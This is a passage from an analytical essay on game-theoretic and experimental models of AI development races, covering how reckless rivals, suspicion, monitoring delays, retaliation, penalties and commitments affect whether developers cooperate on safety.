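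The two firms can stop together even if each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other is irrational and will never stop. If the chance that each firm is rational really is below 8.7 per cent, suspicion does little additional harm, because both firms are rational less than 1 per cent of the time. In all other cases, at least one firm never stops and disaster is certain anyway.

For the less dangerous technology and less patient firms, with *λ* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.3, the boundaries rise to 64 and 90 per cent. These values satisfy all the paper's conditions. News arrives fast enough to rule out an endless race between firms that trust each other completely, but an 11 per cent chance that the rival never stops makes such a race possible again.

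Suspicion can do much more damage in this second example. When trust is just above 64 per cent, both firms are rational about 41 per cent of the time, and if they stop together in those cases, the chance of disaster is 59 per cent. When trust is just below 64 per cent, the firms themselves are almost unchanged, but two rational firms no longer dare to stop, so the chance of disaster is 100 per cent.

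The calculation assumes that the firms correctly estimate how common crazy types are. If they overestimate this, they can race to disaster even when there are no crazy types.

### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

Whether better monitoring helps depends on how the firms are trying to stop. If they have agreed on a date, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other kept its word. The sooner that proof would arrive, the fewer needless risks a firm runs while waiting for it. Faster monitoring therefore makes waiting more tempting, and both firms need more trust in each other to stop on the date.

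Faster news has the opposite effect when a firm is deciding whether to stop first. A rational rival will follow sooner, so the firm needs less trust in its rival to take the risk.

Suppose that trust is 8.3 per cent, with the original figures of *λ* = 1 and *r* = 0.1:

| Average delay | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Stop together, or race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Only race until disaster |
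| Less than 0.56 | One stops and the other follows, though an endless race may still be possible |

Cutting the delay from three units to one would therefore ruin an agreement without replacing it. Cutting the delay to a quarter of a unit would help, but even instant news isn't enough for firms with less than about 4.7 per cent trust.

This trap exists only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent in this example, or 57 and 70 per cent with the less dangerous technology. Firms with more trust become willing to stop first before they lose the ability to stop together. The result is a reason to be wary of half-measures, such as inspections good enough to tempt a developer to wait for the results but too slow to reassure one that moves first. It does not imply that AI developers should hide their progress from one another.

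### Racing and pacing without a reckless type

A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), leaves out the crazy type and lets firms slow down, pause and start again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. A firm "paces" if it moves along with safety research. If a firm pauses while ahead of safety research, the danger remains until the research catches up.

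The profit formula is the same as before, though α must now be larger than β. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), since each gains from its own progress and loses from the other's. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. Comparing these two figures with the hazard gives three possibilities, shown here for α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5:

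| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α = 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

"Hazard" here means the constant rate that would make a race as harmful as the real one, in which the danger can grow as AI gets further ahead of safety research. The table covers firms that respond only to where the race currently stands.

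In the middle row, the firms are moderates in an assurance game. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, firms that start level with safety research get 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing together. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing throughout. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep the race going.

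When the hazard is above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because a short safe period is worth more than the lead the developer gives up. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper limit would fall to 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would then rule out constant racing.

No firm in this model is reckless or suspects another of being so, yet the firms may still race. They race at low hazards because they gain from it, and at intermediate hazards because each expects the other to race. Gan's model, which also has no reckless type, illustrates how strong the ordinary pressure to win can be. In that model, a laboratory slows down only if delay earns a return of 8.3 per cent a month. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the laboratory's disregard for the danger to its two rivals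 for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the other 7.5.

### What suspicion adds

A crazy rival would matter much less in the second model than in the first if firms could see each other's speed immediately. A firm could start pacing, see that its rival was still racing, and speed up again having lost almost nothing. In the first model, a firm that stops can't start again, even if its rival turns out to be crazy, so it has to decide in advance how much it trusts that rival.

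But AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this with a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, then races for ever. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag and keep it afterwards. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other figures as before, their formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time. After a lag that long, the cheat would be 0.3 units ahead, and its profit would be 36 per cent higher than if the firms were level. With a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be at most 0.09. With a hazard above the upper limit of 1, pacing can survive any lag.

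Fudenberg and Koh don't include crazy types in this version, but it is easy to add them. Suppose that a rival either follows the strategy just described or always races. A firm that paces at first will discover a crazy rival one lag later and will never make up the lost ground. The most suspicion it can tolerate is again *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what it gains by pacing with a rational rival instead of cheating, and *b* is what it loses by pacing at first beside a crazy one. For a hazard of 0.9, this gives:

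| Lag before a model becomes visible | Highest tolerable chance that the rival always races |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.61 | 0% |

As the lag shrinks towards zero, the tolerable chance approaches 100 per cent. A longer lag increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from trusting the wrong rival. So a few reckless developers threaten cooperation most when rivals can't see what each other are doing until it's too late to catch up.

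In this version, earlier news always helps, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

### Why a shared disaster may fail to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, also without needing a crazy type. Two players race to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of deploying it safely, in which case it wins a prize *V*. If the deployment goes wrong, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

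- For the player that deploys: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- For the player that waits: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be. But a player expects a net gain from deploying only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

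For example, let *I* be 10, *D* be 1,000 and *π* be 0.8. The suicide region then runs from *V* = 12.5 to *V* = 262.5. At *V* = 100, deploying is worth −130 and letting the rival deploy is worth −200, so each player rushes to deploy first despite the loss. Doubling *D* raises the top of the region to 512.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5.

The algebra is right, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that neither does. Tan acknowledges this and notes that a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint could be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighed the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose whether to race at all, while his are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate.

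Suppose instead that both players get 0 if neither deploys, and that a player who decides to deploy does so before the rival. Waiting is then worth −200 times the chance that the rival deploys. At *V* = 100, a player should wait unless that chance is above 65 per cent. If *D* doubles, the threshold rises to 82.5 per cent. So a worse disaster does encourage restraint when both sides can hold back, and the game becomes an assurance game again.

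This explains most of the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. In their models, a firm that stops can make its rival stop too, so stopping may save it from the disaster. In Tan's model, the rival goes ahead anyway, so waiting saves nobody. Tan in effect gives every player zero trust. *Racing to Ruin* has the same result at zero trust, because racing beside a crazy firm always leaves a firm better off than stopping beside it (1.18 against 0.74 in the example), however high the hazard. Tan's players don't have to be crazy for this to happen, as long as they treat each other as if they were.

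It also affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts everyone to the danger. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, such as a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser, or a financial penalty for unsafe deployment that does not cancel out because it falls on the deployer alone. This is plausible if each side is sure that the other will keep racing regardless. If they have some doubt, a greater fear of disaster could be enough to make both wait.

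The suspicion that Tan does consider is the belief that rivals are less careful, not that they would never stop. It adds what he calls a "saviour premium" to the gain from going first:

*D*(*π* of its own deployment − *π* of its rival's)

If a player puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent, the premium is 50 when the cost of disaster, *D*, is 1,000. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would rather deploy AGI with no commercial value than let its rival go first. The cost of disaster no longer cancels out, and raising it gives the player more reason to hurry.

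Even this player would prefer that nobody deployed. If mutual restraint is possible again and *V* is 100, it should wait unless the chance that its rival deploys is above 52 per cent. For a player that thinks both are equally careful, the threshold is 65 per cent. Five points of doubt about a rival's safety work therefore lower the threshold by 13 points.

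## What mix of players sustains cooperation

Misplaced trust harms a developer less if it can hold back at first and then respond to what its rival does. A small minority of players who behave this way can sometimes make cooperation worthwhile even when most others never cooperate.

### Copying the other player's last move

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. Tit-for-tat, a conditional player, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) argued that this kind of cooperation can get started in a population of uncooperative players and can resist them once established.

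To see how few conditional players it takes, suppose that two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After ten rounds, the player on the left has the following total:

| | Against a conditional player | Against a dominator |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional player** | 30 | 9 |
| **Dominator** | 14 | 10 |

The dominator defects in every round, so it exploits a conditional player once and gets 1 a round after that. If a share *x* of the population is made up of conditional players and the rest are dominators, a conditional player averages 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) and a dominator averages 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*). The conditional player does better when *x* is more than 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

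A conditional player gains 16 by cooperating with another conditional player instead of exploiting it, and loses only 1 by opening peacefully against a dominator. The share of dominators it can tolerate is again *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 16/17. Moehler's moderate, who had a single meeting, could tolerate a third. Vanderschraaf's moderates had many meetings, as conditional players do, but a few dominators could drive them to war because they responded to one stranger's attack by attacking the next stranger.

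The threshold depends heavily on how many rounds the players play together. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, gives a general formula. For these payoffs and *n* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 14 per cent for five rounds and 0.5 per cent for a hundred. With only two rounds, no share is enough.

Nowak and colleagues also asked whether a single conditional player could take over a population of dominators if successful strategies spread but luck plays a large part. In a large population, its chances are better than those of a strategy with no advantage, provided the threshold share is below one third. With these payoffs, the threshold falls below one third when there are more than three rounds. Smaller populations require more rounds, because a player that lets a competitor get ahead has few others against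 whom to make up the difference. A population of five requires at least six rounds, and a population of three requires at least eleven.

Cooperators who never retaliate can undo all this. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how they displace conditional players, who can get stuck retaliating against each other after a single mistake. Dominators then exploit the unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs above, a dominator gets 50 from ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. So a lone dominator in a population where everyone else cooperates will do better than the others if more than four in nine of them cooperate unconditionally.

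### Retaliating against everyone at once

A player using tit-for-tat can punish one player and keep cooperating with another, but an AI developer that speeds up in response to one rival speeds up against all of them. This greatly changes what mix of players can sustain cooperation.

Suppose five players, four conditional players and one dominator, all meet one another in each of ten rounds. If the conditional players can defect against the dominator alone, they average 24.75 per partner and the dominator gets 14. If they have to treat everybody alike, the dominator's first move makes them all defect from the second round on, so they average 11.25 and the dominator still gets 14. When groups of five form at random from a large population, conditional players who have to treat everybody alike must make up about 54 per cent of the population to do better than dominators, compared with 6 per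 cent if they can retaliate individually.

They could be more tolerant and defect only if at least two others do. They would then keep cooperating when faced with one dominator, and average 22.5. But the dominator would get 50, which gives everybody else a good reason to imitate it.

The other difficulty is that the danger is shared. If having a second developer in the race makes disaster more likely, a cautious developer may do better to yield than to race too, and a rival that understands this has little reason to fear retaliation.

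In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the threat of a race can restrain both firms because both dislike the race that would follow. It would not deter a reckless developer that would race anyway. The model also has only two firms, so retaliation never hits a bystander.

### A race in which developers copy success

The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have built a family of models in which developers try a strategy, see how others are doing and tend to copy the successful ones, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* presents the basic version, in which pairs of developers race through a number of rounds towards a large prize.

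In each round, two developers each play safe or unsafe. Safe play costs 1 and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe play is free and moves it at speed *s*, usually 1.5. The developers also share an income of 4 a round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a prize of 10,000. A developer that always plays unsafe has some probability of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

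The population of 100 contains three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional player that opens safe and then copies its rival. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*β* × difference in payoffs))

where *β* is how strongly success influences imitation. If *β* is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, the chance of copying it is 73 per cent. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random too, which is how a new one gets its first foothold.

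When the race is short, at around 100 rounds, the prize outweighs everything else. Let *h* be the chance that an unsafe developer avoids disaster. Measured in prizes per hundred rounds, the payoffs are then roughly:

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | *hs* | *hs*/2 |

The *s* appears because an unsafe developer also reaches the prize sooner. Developers are better off if all play safe than if all play unsafe when 1/2 is more than *hs*/2, which means the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play is the likelier of the two to take over the population only if it does better when half the developers use each strategy. That requires 1/2 to be more than *hs* + *hs*/2, or a risk above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, this gives three regions:

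| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a whole | Strategy that tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Conditional players don't move these boundaries. The unsafe developer is half a step ahead after one round, and it keeps that lead because both developers go at the same speed once the conditional player starts copying it. The unsafe developer therefore still takes the whole prize. Tit-for-tat does well in the prisoner's dilemma because a player's total builds up gradually and one lost round matters little, whereas in a short race the first round can decide who gets the prize.

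Conditional players matter much more if the race is so long that income per round outweighs the prize. If customers never find out about unsafe play, conditional players tend to displace unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, while developers that always play safe need a risk above 0.64 to do so. Part of this success comes from an odd feature of the model, which counts only the winner's shortcuts, so a conditional player that has switched to unsafe play runs no risk of disaster while it stays behind. If the disaster ruins the loser as well, the risk conditional players need rises to 0.5. In that case, they do better than unsafe players at any share when the risk is above 0.5 and at no share when it is below, so there is no threshold share.

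### What counts as a dangerous race

The model measures an outcome by the developers' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, and the worst that can happen to a developer is that it loses its winnings. The first region therefore doesn't show that a 30 per cent risk of disaster is acceptable.

*To regulate or not* includes a version in which the disaster also hits safe developers, and in a short race this doesn't move the boundaries. That result offers limited reassurance, because the disaster takes only a developer's earnings, and a safe developer that has already lost the prize to an unsafe rival has almost no earnings to lose.

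Suppose instead that a disaster also costs both developers *L* times the value of the prize. The two boundaries then become

(1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + 2*L*) and (3 − 1/*s*)/(3 + 2*L*)

When *L* is 0, the thresholds are the original 33 and 78 per cent. When *L* is 10, they fall to 1.6 and 10 per cent, so unsafe play would spread at a risk of 5 per cent even though all the developers would be better off without it. There is still a middle region in which imitation leads developers to the worse choice, but its position depends on how bad the disaster is.

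### Larger groups and an aggressive opening

The short race also has a threshold share. Under the payoffs above, safe developers do better than unsafe ones if they make up more than *hs*/(1 − *hs*) of the population. At *s* = 1.5, no share is enough when the risk is below two thirds.

*To regulate or not* extends the race to groups of *N* developers, in which conditional players switch to unsafe play as soon as anybody in the group has used it. This is general retaliation, and it protects nobody, because the unsafe developers have already secured the prize. The lower boundary between regions stays at 1 − 1/*s*, while the upper one becomes

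1 − 1/(*NHs*)

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With five developers, it rises from 0.78 to 0.94. A safe developer gets part of the prize only if all four of its rivals are safe too. Working out the threshold share from the same payoffs shows how much group size matters:

| Risk of disaster | Share of safe developers needed in pairs | Share needed in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
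| 70% | 82% | No share is enough |
| 80% | 43% | No share is enough |
| 90% | 18% | 87% |
| 95% | 8% | 66% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 40% |

At a 90 per cent risk, safe play can survive in pairs even when four fifths of developers are reckless, but in groups of five it fails if more than about one in eight are reckless.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a second kind of conditional player, which plays unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival. They built the model to interpret an online experiment in which people played a version of the race. Two companies play for at least five rounds and nine on average, the prize is 100, and a setback harms only the company that suffers it.

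The newcomer is very damaging to companies that always play safe. It takes one unsafe step, sees that its rival played safe, and plays safe from then on. It finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize at little risk. In a nine-round race where constant unsafe play would carry a 90 per cent risk, one unsafe round carries a 10 per cent risk. The newcomer's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for each company when both always play safe. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the study.

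*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for language models, reports that the most common strategy is constant unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the aggressive opening at 60 per cent and the safe opening at 90 per cent. At intermediate risk, the chief threat to cautious developers may therefore be a rival that acts unsafely once, early on, and then acts safely.

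The success of the safe opening at 90 per cent should be interpreted with care. Against an unsafe company, a conditional player stays half a step behind for the whole race and so never wins. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that losing protects it, because only a company that wins or ties can suffer the setback. The conditional player ends up with about 17, while two unsafe companies racing each other can expect about 7. A disaster that struck both companies would remove that protection.

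### Unequal networks

In all these versions, any developer can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens if developers compete only with certain rivals and copy only those. It compares a fully mixed population of 100 developers with a square grid of 1,024, each with four neighbours, and with two kinds of "scale-free" network of 1,000. In a scale-free network, most developers have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have a great many. In one of the two kinds, a developer's rivals are often also rivals of each other. Every developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

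The grid made almost no difference. The scale-free networks reduced unsafe play over much of the middle region, where safety is better for everyone but unsafe play normally spreads. Those with tighter clustering reduced it further.

The payoffs suggest why. At a risk of 50 per cent, an unsafe hub gets 0.75 from each safe neighbour, and a safe hub gets 0.5. But neighbours copy a successful hub, and once they do, an unsafe hub gets only 0.375 from each, while a safe hub still gets 0.5. Hubs also do well largely because they are in many races at once. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those of the grid.

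They then made some developers always play safe, beginning with the best connected. In a short race with a 50 per cent risk, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play among the rest. Converting moderately connected developers afterwards added less, and the effect soon levelled off. In a very long race, one always-safe developer at the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everybody safe, even where the model counts safety as the worse outcome. In a fully mixed population, making a tenth of the developers always play safe had very little effect.

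So the share of committed players can matter less than where they are in the network. Cimpeanu and colleagues planted only safe players, so they didn't test whether a single reckless hub could do as much harm as a safe one does good. Their results offer mixed evidence. In the short race, an unsafe hub undermines its own success as others copy it, but in the long race, hubs left to themselves tend towards unsafe play.

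The leading AI developers probably resemble the fully mixed population more than the scale-free network, because each competes with all the others. Hubs may be easier to find among their suppliers, such as a chip supplier or cloud provider that deals with many developers. But these suppliers aren't in the race, and the model doesn't cover them.

### Penalties, rewards and promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers a more precise way to retaliate than speeding up. It adds a developer that always plays safe but gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has played unsafe. This developer might, for example, report the rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

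If each penalty slows both developers by the same amount *u*, the payoffs imply that punishers tend to displace unsafe developers when the risk is above roughly

1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*u*)

(The paper's formula mistakenly multiplies where the derivation gives a division.) With *s* at 1.5, the boundary falls from 0.78 without penalties to 0.67 if *u* is 0.75. If *u* is 1.5, both developers stop, the boundary falls to 0.33, and the middle region disappears. Penalties that hurt the punisher as much as the target usually fail in models of cooperation. They work here because an unsafe developer gains only by reaching the prize, and neither developer can reach it once both have stopped.

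Penalties also create a threshold share where none existed. In a short race between pairs at a 60 per cent risk, safe developers who cannot penalise unsafe ones can't do better than them, whatever their share of the population. If safe developers can stop an unsafe rival, they do better once they make up 38 per cent of the population.

This remedy has the same weakness as tit-for-tat. While every developer is safe, those that leave the punishing to others do just as well as punishers, so punishers may gradually die out, and unsafe developers can then return. In a group of five, a punisher would have another problem, because slowing itself down would put it behind the safe developers as well as the one it was punishing.

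Han and colleagues also tested rewards, in which a developer gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster. Such a developer stays rare because it always does worse than a safe one that accepts help and gives none. It can still displace unsafe developers, but ordinary safe ones can then displace it. In the middle region, penalties reduced unsafe play at least as well as rewards did, unless the rewards slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot.

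At low risk, rewards instead worked better than penalties, because strong penalties suppressed unsafe play that counts as useful innovation in the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a failed product. But if the unknown risk includes a disaster whose harm would far exceed the value of the prize, wrongly discouraging speed is the less harmful mistake, and the case for penalties is stronger.

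Developers could also sort themselves before the race begins. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models two developers that may promise to play safe, with the promise binding only if both make it. Either the injured developer or an outside institution can punish one that breaks it. Some developers play unsafe whenever there is no agreement. They are also conditional players, but they respond to whether a rival promises, before the first step, which is early enough to matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, reports that such promises produced high levels of the most beneficial behaviour in all three regions, because nobody punishes a developer that openly declines.

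An agreement that needs everyone's consent is less likely in a larger group. If one developer in ten would refuse, a pair will agree 81 per cent of the time, but a group of five only 59 per cent.

More recent models include players who aren't racing. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and differ in when they adopt its product and how often they check it. In this model, strong penalties make safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators and commentators. It builds on an earlier finding that safe development depended on users trusting developers only where regulators were effective. Commentators can investigate developers or monitor regulators.

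Customers have an advantage over rival developers as enforcers. A customer who drops an unsafe product punishes only its maker and doesn't add to the danger. But *To regulate or not* suggests that customers' influence is limited. In its model of a short race, the chance that customers discover unsafe development and reject the product has almost no effect, because the lost sales are trivial compared with the prize.

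### Why no percentage carries over

Even within this one family of models, the share of cautious players needed varies enormously. The payoffs give the following figures when the only opponents are developers that always play unsafe:

| Version of the race | Share needed at 60% risk | Share needed at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short race in pairs, always safe | No share is enough | 18% |
| Short race in groups of five, always safe | No share is enough | 87% |
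| Short race in pairs, safe and able to stop an unsafe rival | 38% | 13% |
| Fernández Domingos and Han's race, always safe | 68% | 3% |
| Fernández Domingos and Han's race, conditional with a safe opening | 48% | Any share |

Some of these differences come from seemingly minor technical assumptions. In the older model, unsafe developers finish early and so earn the prize at a faster rate. In Fernández Domingos and Han's version, both companies play for the same number of rounds, so speed decides who wins but doesn't make the prize arrive sooner. This largely explains why a 68 per cent share is enough in one model at a 60 per cent risk, while no share is enough in the other.

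The result also depends on which strategies are permitted. The 48 per cent in the last row rests on the assumption that nobody opens unsafe and then copies. When that strategy is available at a 60 per cent risk, everyone using the safe opening is no longer an equilibrium. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, similarly found in Axelrod's data that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the way of judging success and the particular payoffs.

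Finally, these are shares of the large population from which the racers come, not of the racers themselves. If 10 per cent of that population is reckless, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one reckless developer, and even one would make up a fifth of the group.

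## What people and language models do in experimental races

In a simulated race, the modeller decides which strategies exist, but people who play the same race for money can do as they like. Fernández Domingos and Han based their evolutionary model on an online experiment of this kind. The experiment provides little evidence that reckless players like risk more than the others do. It provides more evidence that recklessness is contagious, though less so than in most of the models.

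### A race between two companies

Each player took the role of a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. As in the model, Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each round also paid a small income:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
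| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the leader won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the race. In the 60 per cent version, a winner that had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

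Unsafe pays more than Safe in every round, so the risk of a setback is the only reason to play Safe. In a race of average length, two players who always play Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect slightly more, 61 units each, if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent.

People's choices barely reflected this. They played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference.

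The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. Unsafe play was significantly more common in that version, but the comparison is weak because about 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk made no significant difference.

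The other preregistered hypothesis was that people who like gambling would play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how they played. This counts against the simplest picture of a reckless developer, as someone with an unusual appetite for risk. It doesn't rule out dominators, because the gambles measured only players' taste for risk and not their wish to beat somebody.

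### How much one player's risk-taking spreads

After rejecting both hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Suppose a player who has just played Safe has an even chance of playing Unsafe next if the rival also played Safe. In the study's most detailed regression, that chance rises to about 65 per cent if the rival played Unsafe.

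The preregistered regression, which accounts for each pair's usual level of unsafe play, gives a figure of only 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). So even the best-supported pattern depends somewhat on the choice of statistical model.

Players who opened with Unsafe were also slightly more likely to play it later. For a player who otherwise had an even chance of playing Unsafe, the chance rose to about 55 per cent, though this effect is again on the edge of significance. Some people may therefore have been a little more aggressive throughout.

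The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes, is one of its less secure results. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who would otherwise have an even chance of playing Unsafe has about a 57 per cent chance when a full step behind. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, being behind is instead associated with a lower chance of playing Unsafe. In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. That may be because people who are inclined to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead.

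To estimate the effect of contagion of this size, suppose every player chooses Unsafe 50 per cent of the time after a rival's Safe move and 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. Two such players will settle at about 59 per cent Unsafe, close to the experiment's overall average of 58. If a rival that never plays Safe replaces one of them, the other rises to 65 per cent, an increase of six percentage points. In a threshold model, the same rival could move a moderate from always playing Safe to always playing Unsafe.

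The average could hide sharper differences between people, though. The same figures would result if 15 per cent of players copied their rival exactly and the rest ignored it. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reuses the data, sorts the players into four rough groups. About half opened aggressively and then tended to reciprocate, and 39 per cent opened cautiously. Another 6 per cent played Unsafe mainly to catch up, and 6 per cent were "persisters", who tended to repeat their own last move. The groups overlap a good deal, and a persister may repeat Safe as readily as Unsafe. But a model with dominators requires only a small minority of players who ignore their rivals.

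The experiment can't show how a reckless minority affects the others, because no rival was scripted to always play Unsafe. A rival's Unsafe move may have been a response to something the player did two rounds earlier, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their figures as cause and effect. Each race also had only two players, so nobody had to decide whether to race because of one reckless rival when three others were cautious. The setback affected only the winner, unlike a disaster that harms everyone.

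The evolutionary model's success in reproducing the results doesn't mean much. With strong imitation of successful players, it predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk, whereas the observed rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. It comes close only when imitation is so weak that a player copies somebody earning 10 units more just 52 per cent of the time. The model's players then hardly respond to payoffs. People may have been similarly insensitive, or may have cared about things that the payoffs leave out, such as winning.

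### Putting free riders among cooperators

Economists have planted uncooperative players in a different sort of experiment, the public-goods game. Each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common project that benefits everyone. A free rider keeps all their money and still benefits from what the others pay for.

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) introduced the usual way of telling the types apart. In its experiment, 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four, each received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. A kept token was worth 1 to its owner. A token in the project was worth 0.4 to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 to the group but left the giver 0.6 worse off. The students then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20.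 They played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did.

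Later studies using the method have found similar proportions. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) classified 55 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), a brain-stimulation study, found 54 and 21 per cent among people who received only a sham treatment. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) extended the method to games with a wider range of incentives. Its results in the standard game largely agreed with earlier ones, and it classified a quarter of the participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators.

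Fischbacher and colleagues used their result to explain why giving declines in nearly all public-goods games that last several rounds. A conditional cooperator who sees a free rider gives less, the others see this and cut back too, and so on. The arithmetic is simple if each cooperator gives a fixed fraction *k* of what the other three gave on average in the last round. With *f* free riders in a group of four, every round multiplies a cooperator's contribution by

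*k*(3 − *f*)/3

If the cooperators start at 10 tokens, they end up giving:

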